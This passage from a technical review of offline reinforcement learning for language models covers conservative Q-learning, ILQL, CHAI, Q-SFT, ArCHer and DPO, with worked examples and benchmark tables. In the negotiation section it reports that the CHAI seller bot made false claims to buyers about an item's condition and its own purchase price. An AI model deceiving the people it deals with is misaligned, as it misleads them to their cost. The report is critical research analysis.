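where π_data is the behaviour policy. Suppose the policy writes C after B with probability 0.8, while the data contain it with frequency 0.2. The estimate for C is then 3α below its target, and the estimate for D is 0.75α above. Averaged over the policy's choices, the value of the text "B" comes out 2.25α too low. This average is never negative, because it equals

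Σ_a (π(a | s) − π_data(a | s))² / π_data(a | s)

The guarantee thus covers only the policy's average value at each text in the dataset, so the estimate for a single token such as D can still be too high. An earlier form of the penalty lowers estimates without raising those of recorded tokens, which extends the guarantee to every action value. Kumar and colleagues found that its estimates were much lower than necessary and that its policies usually did worse.

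The sum above measures divergence from the behaviour policy and plays the same role as the KL penalty in PPO. Another theorem in the CQL paper shows that the policy with the highest value under CQL's estimates maximises reward, as estimated from the data, minus α times this divergence. The divergence penalises choices that are rare in the data much more than KL does. If a policy always picks a token that the data contain one time in a thousand, the KL divergence is 6.9 and CQL's divergence is 999.

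The theorem assumes that every possible action has a nonzero frequency at every recorded state, which isn't true of language data. Without this condition, the formula divides by zero, as it would for E. The main proof also assumes that values are stored separately in a table. Kumar and colleagues extend it to linear functions and some simplified neural networks, but leave deep networks to future work. The result for the complete algorithm also requires the policy to change slowly.

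For the lower bound to hold, α must also be large enough to outweigh sampling error, and the minimum α falls as the dataset grows. When each recorded step shows the exact reward and the only possible next text, there is no sampling error, so any positive α is enough. A valid lower bound can still be useless, because an estimate of −1,000 would satisfy it for every completion in the example.

In practice, CQL's estimates were 7 to 43 points below the true values on all three robot datasets that Kumar and colleagues checked. Taking the lower of two networks' estimates, a common way to prevent overestimation, gave values that were too high by millions or more.

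### Results on robots and Atari games

The main tests used D4RL, a collection of data recorded from simulated robot tasks on which an expert scores about 100. They compared conservative Q-learning with plain imitation of the data and several reinforcement learning methods, including BEAR. The table gives averages over four random seeds.

| Task and data | Imitation | Best other method | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
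| Two-legged walker, mediocre policy | 6.6 | 81.3 | 79.2 |
| Two-legged walker, random and expert policies mixed | 0.7 | 2.7 | 91.1 |
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 0 | 0 | 61.2 |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 0 | 0 | 15.8 |
| Robot hand turning a pen, human demonstrations | 34.4 | 8.1 | 37.5 |
| Robot hand turning a pen, demonstrations plus imitations of them | 56.9 | 26.5 | 39.2 |

CQL had little advantage when a single policy produced the data. Its largest gains came on mixed data and on the mazes, where no single recording contains a good route from start to finish and the learner has to combine parts of several. Imitation can't do this because it copies good and bad steps alike. But on the pen task with cloned demonstrations, imitation did better than CQL.

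The Atari tests are closer to text generation, because the player chooses from a fixed list of actions. Kumar and colleagues trained CQL and two other DQN variants on 1% or 10% of the steps recorded while a DQN learned to play. With 1%, CQL beat both variants on all five games. It scored 14,012 on Q*bert and 61 on Breakout, while the better of the other two scored 384 and 11. With 10%, CQL was ahead on three of the five games. They used α = 4 with 1% of the steps and α = 1 with 10%, which fits the theory that less pessimism is needed with more data.

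### Why α is hard to set

In the example one can work out exactly where the two terms of the loss balance. For a recorded token, the estimate settles at

Q(s, a) = y + α [1 − softmax probability / frequency in the data]

The next table uses this formula. E's estimate is so low that it no longer matters, except in the first row, where no penalty lowers it.

| α | C after A | D after A | C after B | D after B | Completion the policy writes | Its reward |
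|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0 | AE | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.06 | BC | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.14 | AC | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | −0.08 | 0.27 | AC | 0.6 |

At α = 0.1, CQL finds the best completion. Above about 0.2, the estimate for C after B is so low that A looks like the better first token. Above about 0.53, the worthless D ranks higher than C after B, only because it is four times as common in the data.

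A very small α lowers E's estimate slowly, and in a real network other updates can raise it again through the shared parameters. The right α also depends on the scale of the reward, since multiplying every reward by ten makes the same α much weaker relative to the Bellman term. A developer working offline can't score new completions to see which α works.

Kumar and colleagues also tried adjusting α automatically. They set a threshold τ for the bracketed term in the penalty, raising α when the term exceeded τ and lowering it otherwise. On a medium-sized maze, this raised the success rate to 53%, from 21% with α fixed at 5. But τ then matters as much as α did. At τ = 2, α sometimes grew into the millions and the value estimates fell to around minus a million. At τ = 10, the estimates rose above a million on some tasks with human demonstrations, while τ = 5 worked.

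They chose τ by checking whether the estimates on recorded actions looked plausible. This check requires no new trials, but plausible estimates don't guarantee a good policy. They also had no equivalent of a validation score for deciding when to stop training, so they fixed the number of gradient steps in advance.

### With tokens as actions, the penalty is supervised training

For a language model, the penalty takes a familiar form. Moving Q(s, a) inside the logarithm gives

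log Σ_a′ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) = −log [exp Q(s, a) / Σ_a′ exp Q(s, a′)]

The right-hand side is the cross-entropy loss of supervised fine-tuning, with the action values in place of the logits. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) point out in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* that it takes no more computation than ordinary language-model training. For robots, whose actions are continuous, CQL has to estimate the sum from sampled actions. *Learning Reliable Parking Policies via Offline Reinforcement Learning with Quantized Action Representations* (2026) avoids this by first converting a car's movements into a limited set of tokens.

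The identity means that being conservative about tokens amounts to imitating the data. As α grows, the action values turn into the logits of a supervised model, and the token with the highest value becomes the most common one in the data. *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (2023) describes this kind of penalty as a way to keep the policy close to the pre-trained model.

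The two terms also need different scales. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, true action values differ by at most 1. But for a softmax over GPT-2's vocabulary to give one token a probability of 0.5, the values of the other 50,256 tokens, if all equal, must be about 10.8 lower. The penalty therefore pushes most estimates far below any reward the model could receive. This does no harm if the policy only needs to avoid those tokens, but it can obscure small differences in reward between two sensible tokens.

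In early experiments, Snell and colleagues had to tune α carefully when they generated text from the conservative action values alone. Almost any small α below 1 worked when they instead used the values to adjust the probabilities of a separate supervised model, because that model already kept the text close to the data.

### CHAI: choosing among complete replies

Offline learning suits negotiating chatbots because practising on people is slow and expensive, and practising on a simulated buyer encourages the chatbot to exploit the simulation, sometimes in unintelligible language. *CHAI* (Verma, Fu and colleagues, 2022) trained a seller on CraigslistBargain, a dataset of 6,682 real advertisements and negotiations about them between people paid to play buyer and seller. At each turn, a player can send a message, offer a price, or accept or reject an offer.

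CHAI treats an entire reply as one action, so the final reward passes back through only a few turns instead of hundreds of tokens, and a language model generates the reply's wording. The reward is ten times the sale price divided by the list price, or −20 if the negotiation ends in a rejection.

To build CHAI, Verma and colleagues first fine-tuned the medium-sized GPT-2 on the dialogues, replacing each price with a placeholder. They then trained a small critic with two layers of 256 units to estimate action values from GPT-2's internal representations.

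1. GPT-2 reads the advertisement and the conversation and writes five candidate replies.
2. The software draws five prices, each between 70% and 100% of the last price offered.
3. It combines every reply with every price, which gives 25 candidates.
4. The critic estimates the value of each candidate.
5. The software picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(Q). Always taking the highest value made the conversations repetitive.

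Training also uses candidates: the target takes the highest value among a few replies written by GPT-2, rather than among all possible replies. The critic therefore doesn't have to evaluate arbitrary strings of words, and a maximum over fewer candidates is less biased. To save time, Verma and colleagues generated five replies for every recorded step in advance and reused them. Snell and colleagues still consider this generation a computationally demanding part of the method, which learning token by token avoids.

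This basic version is called CHAI-prop. CHAI-CQL adds the conservative penalty. CHAI-BRAC instead learns which prices to propose and is penalized for deviating from the prices people offered.

### Negotiation results

The team tested each seller in 200 negotiations with each of five simulated buyers. The baselines were the fine-tuned GPT-2 without a critic and two older systems. One, by He, Chen, Balakrishnan and Liang (2018), uses reinforcement learning to choose a type of move, such as a counter-offer, and then retrieves suitable text. The other, by Lewis and colleagues (2017), generates its own text. Revenue is a fraction of the list price, and failed negotiations count as zero.

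| Seller | Negotiations ending in a sale | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|
| CHAI-CQL | 88.7% | 0.67 |
| CHAI-prop | 81.9% | 0.65 |
| CHAI-BRAC | 79.8% | 0.65 |
| Retrieval, rewarded for long conversations | 80.4% | 0.66 |
| Retrieval, rewarded for fair prices | 72.8% | 0.54 |
| Retrieval, rewarded for high prices | 42.4% | 0.42 |
| Lewis and colleagues, reinforcement learning | 78.1% | 0.28 |
| Lewis and colleagues, supervised | 43.2% | 0.28 |
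| GPT-2 without a critic | 32.9% | 0.21 |

Ranking the replies with a critic more than tripled GPT-2's revenue, and the conservative penalty added only a little more. CHAI-CQL closed more sales than CHAI-prop but at slightly lower prices, about 76% of the list price against 79%. Nearly all of its extra sales were to two rule-based buyers. Verma and colleagues conclude that the choice among the three versions matters far less than combining a language model with a critic. This makes sense because GPT-2 has already removed most of the strange replies that the penalty is meant to guard against.

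Sixteen people also negotiated with CHAI-prop, GPT-2 alone and the retrieval system rewarded for high prices. They rated CHAI-prop's coherence at 3.9 out of 5, against 2.7 for GPT-2 and 2.5 for the retrieval system. No one evaluated CHAI-CQL with human buyers, and the simulated buyers all came from the same family as the retrieval system, so its results may not carry over to people.

The choice of reward made a larger difference than the penalty. In a separate test, each version of CHAI conducted 50 negotiations against one rule-based buyer. The version rewarded only for the sale price sold 34% of the time and had a revenue of 0.29. With the −20 for rejections, revenue was 0.51, and with a larger deduction it was 0.68. The price-only reward is ten times the revenue, since failed negotiations count as zero, yet it produced the lowest revenue of the five rewards tested. Errors in the critic's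 values are a likely reason, since this version asked for 96% of the list price on average. Larger rewards and penalties also make choices based on exp(Q) less random, which may have helped the other versions.

CHAI also made false statements. While selling a wireless router, it told a buyer that the device had a small scratch and later denied it. While selling a couch, it asked $66 and then said it had paid $65 for the couch and love seat together. The reward depended only on the outcome of the sale, and Verma and colleagues acknowledge that it didn't encourage truthfulness. Pessimism about unfamiliar replies wouldn't fix this, because a false claim about an item's condition can be typical of the data.

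### The objection that good choices can be rare

In the two-token example, C after B is the best choice, but a large α makes CQL rank it below D because it is uncommon. CQL can likewise undervalue a good bargaining tactic that human sellers seldom use. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested this on two simulated robots by mixing expert recordings with random ones. CQL's performance fell as the random share grew, even though the expert's choices were still in the data. The paper also proposes a less pessimistic version that lets the policy depart from the behaviour policy within a tolerance.

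The maze results count in CQL's favor, because it learned routes that no recording contained. It discourages unusual actions but allows new combinations of common ones. A rare choice can also remain the highest-ranked if its reward is high enough and α is small, as BC does at α = 0.1.

A deeper problem is that the penalty depends on a token's frequency, regardless of how much evidence there is about it. In a thousand completions from the reference model, BC appears about a hundred times and scores 1.0 every time, so there is no reason to doubt its value. CQL still penalises C after B as heavily as if it had appeared once in five tries. Kumar and colleagues sketch a version that divides the correction by how often the action occurs in the data, so that it disappears as evidence accumulates. Counting is easy in a small table but hard in language, where most partial texts occur only once.

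Excessive pessimism causes a different problem when training continues online. In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) found that CQL's estimates on a simulated robot task were far below the true values, and that the policy got worse when it began to collect new experience. Suppose CQL has given C after A a value of −3, although its true value is 0.6. The first time the policy tries E, it earns 0, which looks like an improvement, so it starts to abandon C. The policy recovers only after enough new samples have brought the estimates to a realistic scale.

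Their remedy, calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL), changes one line of the penalty. It replaces the estimates being pushed down, Q(s, a), with

max(Q(s, a), V_ref(s))

Here V_ref(s) is the value of a simpler policy, usually the behaviour policy. The software can estimate this value from the rewards that followed s in the data. Once an estimate falls below this level, the penalty stops pushing it down. After A, the average recorded reward is 0.5, so E's estimate would stop falling at about 0.5, still below C's true value of 0.6. Cal-QL did better than the earlier methods on 9 of 11 robot tasks that combined offline training with further practice.

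Calibration only partly protects rare choices. After B, the average recorded reward is 0.2, so the penalty could still lower C's value from 1.0 to 0.2 before the limit took effect. The policy would then prefer A as the first token and still miss the best completion.

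## Implicit language Q-learning and multi-turn tasks

In conservative Q-learning, the training target uses the highest value among all possible next tokens, and a penalty lowers the values of tokens that the data don't contain. Implicit Q-learning, which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine introduced in 2021, leaves those tokens out of the target. A year later, Snell and colleagues adapted it to text as implicit language Q-learning (ILQL) and tested it on word games, dialogues and Reddit comments. Other researchers have since tried it on longer tasks, with mixed results.

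### Expectiles: a maximum over recorded choices

In place of the maximum over the whole vocabulary, ILQL uses an expectile, which lies between the average and the maximum of the recorded choices. It fits V(s) by minimising

|τ − 1(u < 0)| u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

over the recorded tokens. Here τ is the expectile level, unrelated to the threshold for tuning CQL. The term 1(u < 0) equals 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise, so an error has weight τ when V is below the token's value and 1 − τ when V is above it. At τ = 0.5 the weights are equal, and the best V is the average. At τ = 0.9 an error below the token's value costs nine times as much as an equal error above it, which pulls V up towards the best recorded token. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the maximum over the tokens in the data.

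In the two-token example, C follows B 20% of the time and is worth 1.0, while D is worth 0. The best V for the text "B" satisfies

τ × 0.2 × (1 − V) = (1 − τ) × 0.8 × V

The same calculation for A, with C worth 0.6 and D worth 0.4, gives V = 0.4 + 0.2τ.

| τ | Value of A | Value of B | Preferred first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | A |
| 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.37 | A |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.50 | A |
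| 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.69 | B |
| 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.96 | B |

One-step value learning corresponds to τ = 0.5. It estimates how well the recorded continuations of each token turned out and picks the token with the highest estimate. It chooses A because most recorded completions that start with B end in D, even though the new policy would follow B with C. Multi-step learning values each token assuming that good choices follow it, so it chooses B. ILQL does this only when τ is high enough, above about 0.84 in this example. The estimate for E does not affect any of these values because no recorded completion contains AE.

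Snell and colleagues give a similar example with film reviews. Reviews that begin "The movie was" are mostly positive and those that begin "The movie wasn't" are mostly negative, but the most positive reviews begin "The movie wasn't".

Since most long partial texts occur only once in a dataset, ILQL can find a better continuation only if the network generalizes across similar texts. If the network learned a separate value for each text, then for any τ, V would equal the value of the one recorded token.

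### The loss and the decoding rule

For each recorded step, ILQL's loss is

loss = [r + γ V(s′) − Q(s, a)]² + |τ − 1(u < 0)| u² + α [log Σ_a′ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)]

with u = Q⁻(s, a) − V(s). The target network Q⁻ follows the trained network slowly, moving 0.5% of the way towards it at each update. It has two outputs for action values, and the software takes the lower of the two.

The first term trains Q towards the reward plus the value of the next text. Because this term is an ordinary squared error, Q averages over the different replies that another speaker might give. The expectile in the second term applies to the policy's own choices. If ILQL used an expectile in both terms, a poor question that once drew a lucky answer could look like a good one.

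The third term is the penalty from CQL. The targets don't need it, but the decoding rule does. ILQL has no separately trained policy. When it writes text, it takes the probabilities of a supervised model, π_ref, and adjusts them with the learned values:

log π(a | s) = log π_ref(a | s) + w [Q(s, a) − V(s)] + constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The policy has the same form as the exact solution for reward with a KL penalty, with w in place of 1/β. At w = 0 the policy is the supervised model, and as w grows it increasingly follows the values. In the example with τ = 0.9, the policy starts with B 71% of the time at w = 8 and 86% at w = 16. A developer can change w without retraining anything.

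A supervised model gives nearly every token some probability, so errors in the values of unrecorded tokens can return at this stage. Suppose the model gives E a probability of 0.001 after A, and the estimate for E is still 1.5. At w = 8, the adjusted policy would write E after A 69% of the time. The CQL term prevents this by lowering E's estimate during training. Removing the supervised model's least likely tokens also often works, but Snell and colleagues found that the CQL term needed less tuning. They set α to 1 for dialogues, 0.25 for Reddit comments and 0.0001 for Wordle.

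All the models were versions of GPT-2 small. Training uses three networks (the supervised model, the value network and its slow copy) and takes about twice as long as ordinary fine-tuning. Generating text uses two networks.

### Wordle

In Wordle, the player has six attempts to guess a five-letter word and learns after each attempt which letters are correct, misplaced or absent. The player loses one point for every wrong guess.

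Snell and colleagues first built a dataset with the same problem as the two-token example. A strong player produced 9% of the games. Another 45.5% came from a player that copied the strong player's first two guesses and then kept repeating them, and the rest came from a mediocre player. About 83% of the games with the strong opening therefore went badly, much as 80% of completions that start with B end in D. ILQL tended to give higher values to the strong player's moves, while one-step learning gave higher values to the mediocre player's.

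The advantage was much smaller on data from people. The team collected 214,930 games from Twitter. Players had posted the colours of their results but not their guesses, so the team filled in words that fitted the colours. ILQL averaged −2.13, one-step learning −2.23 and plain fine-tuning −2.61. Filtered fine-tuning, which imitates only the highest-scoring games, averaged −2.38. Learning values over one step therefore took 0.38 fewer guesses per game than plain fine-tuning, and learning them over several steps took another 0.10 fewer.

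### Dialogues with different rewards

In the visual dialogue task, one model asks questions about an image it can't see, and another model answers. The questioner loses a point for every turn until the answers make the right image easy enough to identify. Snell and colleagues also tried two harsher rewards. One deducts two more points whenever the answer is exactly "yes" or "no", and the other does so for a longer list of uninformative answers. The questioner therefore has to avoid questions that the other model would answer this way.

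| Method | Standard reward | "Yes/no" reward | Broader penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |
| One-step learning | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| Fine-tuning | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |

With the standard reward, the differences are within the margin of error, because the recorded questions were already close to the best possible. Under the harsher rewards, the same recordings score poorly and value learning helps a lot. On the "yes/no" reward, one-step learning gains almost 5 points over plain fine-tuning, and ILQL gains another 0.34.

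That last gain may be partly luck. Snell and colleagues report each method's best result across several choices of hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before or after training. They tried 12 combinations of τ and w for ILQL but only three values of w for one-step learning, which gave ILQL more chances at a high score. The gap of about one point under the broader penalty is more convincing.

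They also compared ILQL with other methods on the "yes/no" reward. The spread is the standard deviation of each method's scores across the settings they tried.

| Method | Best score | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| ILQL | −5.57 | 0.46 |
| CHAI | −5.57 | 1.11 |
| ILQL with whole questions as actions | −5.89 | 0.51 |
| One-step learning | −5.91 | 0.35 |
| ILQL with a separately trained policy | −5.96 | 2.82 |
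| Decision transformer | −6.70 | 1.15 |
| Token-level CQL | −7.32 | 1.98 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | −7.48 | 0.72 |

A decision transformer is a supervised model that learns to generate text matching a specified reward, so a user can ask for a high one. Token-level CQL had a lower score and a wider spread, which suggests that the conservative penalty alone doesn't make the maximum Q-value over the whole vocabulary reliable.

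When well tuned, CHAI, the negotiation system that ranks complete replies, did as well as ILQL but was less stable. It took 12.1 seconds per dialogue, versus 5.1 for ILQL on the same kind of processor. It also needed more than 30 hours before training to generate alternative questions for the recorded dialogues.

### Reddit comments and noisy rewards

For the third test, ILQL learned from 4 million Reddit comments. One reward came from a toxicity filter, which gave 0 to harmless comments, −5 to moderately toxic ones and −10 to very toxic ones. The other gave 10 to comments with a positive number of upvotes and 0 otherwise. ILQL and one-step learning both scored a perfect 0 on the toxicity reward, while filtered fine-tuning scored −0.74.

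Filtering works poorly with noisy labels because a bad comment that gets a good label by luck enters the training set. A value learner can average over many similar comments. Snell and colleagues tested this by relabelling the moderately toxic comments at random as either harmless or very toxic. Filtered fine-tuning fell to −1.61, while both value methods stayed at 0.

In the upvote task, one set of models learned from people's actual votes and another from a separate model's predictions of them. The separate model also scored all the results, because human raters couldn't reliably predict upvotes. One-step learning matched ILQL's perfect 10 when trained on the predictions, but scored 6.23 to ILQL's 9.83 when trained on real votes. It's unclear how much of this gap comes from multi-step learning, since ILQL used τ = 0.6, which targets a value only slightly above the average.

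High scores also came with less variety. In 282 of 289 comparisons, people judged sets of comments from the toxicity-trained ILQL to be more diverse at w = 4 than at w = 32. The models trained for upvotes all averaged −5.00 on the toxicity test, with no variation, which suggests they kept producing similar, moderately toxic comments.

### ILQL, Monte Carlo values and PPO compared

*LMRL Gym* compares these methods on eight tasks, two of which have an extra version that hides the player's location. Each task has a dataset and a simulator. The games use GPT-2 small, and the dialogues use larger versions with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The dialogue simulators and data come from language models, so the results don't show how well the policies would do with people.

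The Monte Carlo method is a form of one-step learning, since it trains action values on the rewards that followed each action in the data. PPO, by contrast, could play against the simulator for up to 100,000 samples.

The table gives average rewards, and higher is better. *LMRL Gym* also publishes scores on a scale from 0 to 100, but some don't match its stated formula. For the car sale, only these rescaled scores are available.

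| Task | Fine-tuning | Filtered fine-tuning | Monte Carlo values | ILQL | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | −72.1 | −56.4 | −48.1 | −6.97 | −37.7 |
| Maze, location hidden | −79.5 | −82.9 | −80.3 | −52.9 | −91.7 |
| Text navigation | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Text navigation, location hidden | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Wordle | −2.81 | −2.85 | −2.16 | −2.04 | −2.63 |
| Chess | −22.3 | −56.5 | −28.2 | −21.4 | −16.0 |
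| Chess endgames | 0.11 | −0.44 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Twenty Questions | −16.0 | −14.6 | −13.9 | −14.2 | −14.9 |
| Guess My City | −17.0 | −15.2 | −11.2 | −12.5 | −15.1 |
| Car sale (rescaled) | 44.5 | 54.8 | 57.2 | 46.3 | 50.5 |

ILQL did best in both mazes, where only 11% of recorded attempts reach the goal and a good route has to combine parts of several. Monte Carlo values did better than ILQL in all three dialogue tasks. *LMRL Gym* suggests that bootstrapping is harder to scale to complex text. The choice of τ may also matter, since ILQL used 0.99 in the mazes but 0.7 in the dialogues. In the two-token example, 0.7 isn't high enough for ILQL to prefer B, so the dialogue results are weak evidence about stronger multi-step learning.

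PPO's ability to explore helped most in the chess endgames. In full chess games, PPO had the best score, but all the methods did worse than the players in the data, and about a quarter of ILQL's moves were illegal. In the maze with the location hidden, PPO did worse than the supervised model it started from.

*LMRL Gym* attributes PPO's weak results in the mazes and Wordle to unstable training or too few samples. Its developers tried to steady PPO by tuning the KL penalty and, for Wordle, by adding a supervised loss, but say further work is needed. They used λ = 0.95 throughout. A higher value might have helped, as suggested by the results that Ahmadian and colleagues and DeepSeek got with λ = 1.

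### Storing values in token probabilities

ILQL adds new output layers for its values that start from random weights. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024) argue in *Q-SFT* that this throws away much of what the model learned in pre-training. Their method stores the values in the token probabilities that a language model already produces.

Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to give the recorded token all the probability. Q-SFT gives it a share y between 0 and 1 and spreads the rest evenly over the other tokens. If K is the size of the vocabulary, the loss is

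loss = −y log p(a | s) − [(1 − y)/(K − 1)] Σ_{a′≠a} log p(a′ | s)

The share is a Q-learning target:

y = r + γ max_a′ [p⁻(a′ | s′) / π_ref(a′ | s′)]

where p⁻ comes from a slow copy of the network. This requires the total reward to lie between 0 and 1.

Averaged over the data, a token's probability p is close to its frequency multiplied by its value. After B in the two-token example, C gets about 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.2 and D gets about 0. Dividing by the frequencies recovers the values 1.0 and 0, so the target for B is 1.0, while the target for A is 0.6. The division is reliable only for tokens that occur in the data, because for others it divides one tiny probability by another.

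To write text, Q-SFT multiplies the supervised model's probabilities by exp(w p), without dividing p by the token's frequency, so rare tokens are at a disadvantage. If BD earned 0.3 instead of 0, p would be 0.24 for D and 0.20 for C, and the adjustment would favour D even though C leads to more than three times the reward. Hong and colleagues prove that p never exceeds a token's true value, except for tokens with negligible values, but this conservatism has the same drawback as CQL's.

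In tests with GPT-2 medium, Q-SFT scored −13.1 on Twenty Questions, against −14.2 for ILQL and −17.3 for fine-tuning. On Wordle, where Q-SFT and ILQL both started from random weights, ILQL was slightly ahead, with −2.08 against −2.11. In training runs on only 10% of the Twenty Questions data, Q-SFT's lead grew with the size of the pre-trained model, which supports the argument about pre-training.

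The difference was larger on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks with text and images. Averaged over six types of task, Q-SFT succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 14% for fine-tuning and 10% for ILQL. The recorded attempts in the training data succeeded 34% of the time overall, so none of the three methods matched its data, although the mix of tasks may differ.

### Critics that score whole turns

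Learning token by token becomes slow when a task has many turns. On one task in *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024), ILQL took more than 10 days to converge, while filtered fine-tuning took less than one day. Critics that evaluate whole turns, like CHAI's, avoid this slowdown, but CHAI chose among replies from a fixed language model, which limits how much the policy can improve.

ArCHer combines a critic for whole turns with a policy that learns token by token:

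1. The policy carries out a task, such as finding a product in an online shop, and the software stores every turn.
2. An action-value network learns to predict the value of each stored turn, with r + γ V(s′) as its target.
3. The current policy writes new turns for the stored situations. A second network, V, learns the average value of these turns.
4. A policy gradient changes the token probabilities, using the advantage of each complete turn as its reward.

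Only the first step requires interaction with the outside world, such as a website or a person. The critic can reuse old interactions, and the policy can train against the critic without new ones. The method also doesn't need a maximum over possible replies, because V averages over the replies the current policy would generate.

Zhou and colleagues report that ArCHer needs about a hundredth as many interactions as on-policy methods such as PPO, and that it works with models of up to 7 billion parameters. This saving applies when ArCHer collects new interactions during training. Hong and colleagues tested an offline version on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where it scored 0.57, compared with 0.55 for fine-tuning and 0.63 for Q-SFT.

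*Digi-Q* (2025) applies value learning to agents that operate Android devices, using recorded data. It first fine-tunes a vision-language model so that its internal representations carry the information needed to judge actions, then trains the critic on those representations. The policy learns from whichever of several candidate actions the critic ranks highest. The paper reports substantial improvements but warns that continuing training online would require a more robust critic, because the policy would keep moving away from the one that produced the data.

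### Better data against better algorithms

More recent results suggest that the choice between ILQL and Monte Carlo values matters less than which recorded conversations a model learns from. In *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning*, Verma, Tec and colleagues (2026) compared the two on Twenty Questions, car sales and WebShop. They tested each policy on categories missing from its main training data, such as new kinds of product. They also weighted each recorded conversation and adjusted the weights during training to improve results on a small validation set.

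The table gives average rewards. The smaller datasets have about a tenth as many recordings as the larger ones.

| Task and model | Data | Monte Carlo | ILQL | Monte Carlo, weighted | ILQL, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen 3.5 9B | small | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| WebShop, Llama 3 8B | small | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| WebShop, Llama 3 8B | large | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
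| Car sale, GPT-2 | small | 26.7 | 27.2 | 36.3 | 29.1 |
| Car sale, GPT-2 | large | 32.3 | 35.3 | 41.3 | 37.6 |
| Twenty Questions, GPT-2 | small | 1.01 | 0.38 | 2.90 | 0.51 |
| Twenty Questions, GPT-2 | large | 2.22 | 2.60 | 3.83 | 5.38 |

More data favoured ILQL on Twenty Questions but Monte Carlo values on WebShop, so the amount of data alone doesn't determine which method is better. Weighting the recordings improved every result, often by more than the difference between the two methods. But the validation set came from the same categories as the test set, and the policy also trained on it directly, so some of the improvement may come from training on more relevant examples.

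Adding unweighted conversations generated by the model itself lowered ILQL's reward in five of seven settings. Such conversations increase the data's coverage, but their quality varies widely.

### When multi-step learning is worth its cost

Multi-step offline learning helps most when the data contain good choices scattered among mediocre attempts, as in the mazes. When the data are close to the best possible, as with the standard visual dialogue reward, fine-tuning does just as well with about half the training compute. If good choices are too scarce, there may be little to combine, and Snell and colleagues caution that ILQL may not work on highly suboptimal datasets.

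Multi-step learning is more useful in long interactions, because the value of an early choice can depend on many later ones, but it is also slower and less accurate. Critics that evaluate whole turns reduce this problem. Monte Carlo values avoid bootstrapping and did better in the *LMRL Gym* dialogues, so it is sensible to test them before committing to ILQL. Yang and colleagues find that nearly all reinforcement learning for language models still uses Monte Carlo credit assignment, although they note arguments that critics could help with long tasks.

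With a good simulator, PPO can discover moves that are missing from the data, and ArCHer can learn more from each trial. Offline learning makes more sense when live trials are expensive. But the offline ILQL experiments still used simulators to choose τ and w, and the published scores are for the best settings, so a developer with only recorded data may get worse results.

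## Preference data without new samples: DPO and the gap to online training

ILQL learns from recorded text with rewards, but many preference datasets contain only pairs of answers and a record of which one a labeller preferred. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on such pairs without using a reward model or critic, or generating new text. It became popular for open models soon after it was published in 2023. In 2024, several teams got better results than DPO from the same comparisons by using PPO or other online training, in which the policy keeps generating new text and a reward model scores it. Later experiments suggest that fresh samples matter more than the choice between DPO and a policy gradient.

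### From the optimal policy to a loss

The derivation in *Direct Preference Optimization* by Rafailov and colleagues starts from the exact solution for reward with a KL penalty:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The unknown Z(x) cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the difference between the scores of two completions for the same prompt. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss, with the policy being trained in place of π*, gives the DPO loss:

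loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

DPO uses β log(π/π_ref) as an implicit reward in place of the reward model's score, so a single stage of supervised training both fits the reward and finds the best policy for it.

In the two-token example, suppose a labeller prefers BC to BD, and β = 0.5. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. The optimal policy writes BC with probability 0.293 and BD with probability 0.158. The implicit rewards are then 0.5 × log(0.293/0.10) = 0.54 and 0.5 × log(0.158/0.40) = −0.46. Their difference is 1.0, which equals the difference between the true rewards, and the loss is 0.31.

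Each gradient step raises the log-probability of the preferred completion and lowers that of the other. Its size is proportional to σ(implicit reward of the loser − implicit reward of the winner), so it is larger when the policy ranks the pair wrongly. When the implicit reward of BC is 1.0 higher than that of BD, a label for BC has a weight of 0.27 and a label for BD has a weight of 0.73. If 73% of the labels favor BC, these updates balance and the gap stays at 1.0, as it does for a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

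### Reading token values from log-probabilities

The DPO loss treats a whole completion as one action. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues show that the trained model also has a token-by-token interpretation. With a KL penalty, the best achievable value of a partial text is

V(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/β), where Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

and the optimal policy satisfies

β log(π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

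The right-hand side is an advantage, so if DPO has found the optimal policy, we can compute each token's advantage by comparing the policy's log-probabilities with the reference model's. The table shows these advantages for the example at β = 0.5.

| Text so far | Next token | Q | V of the text so far | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | A | 0.51 | 0.46 | +0.05 |
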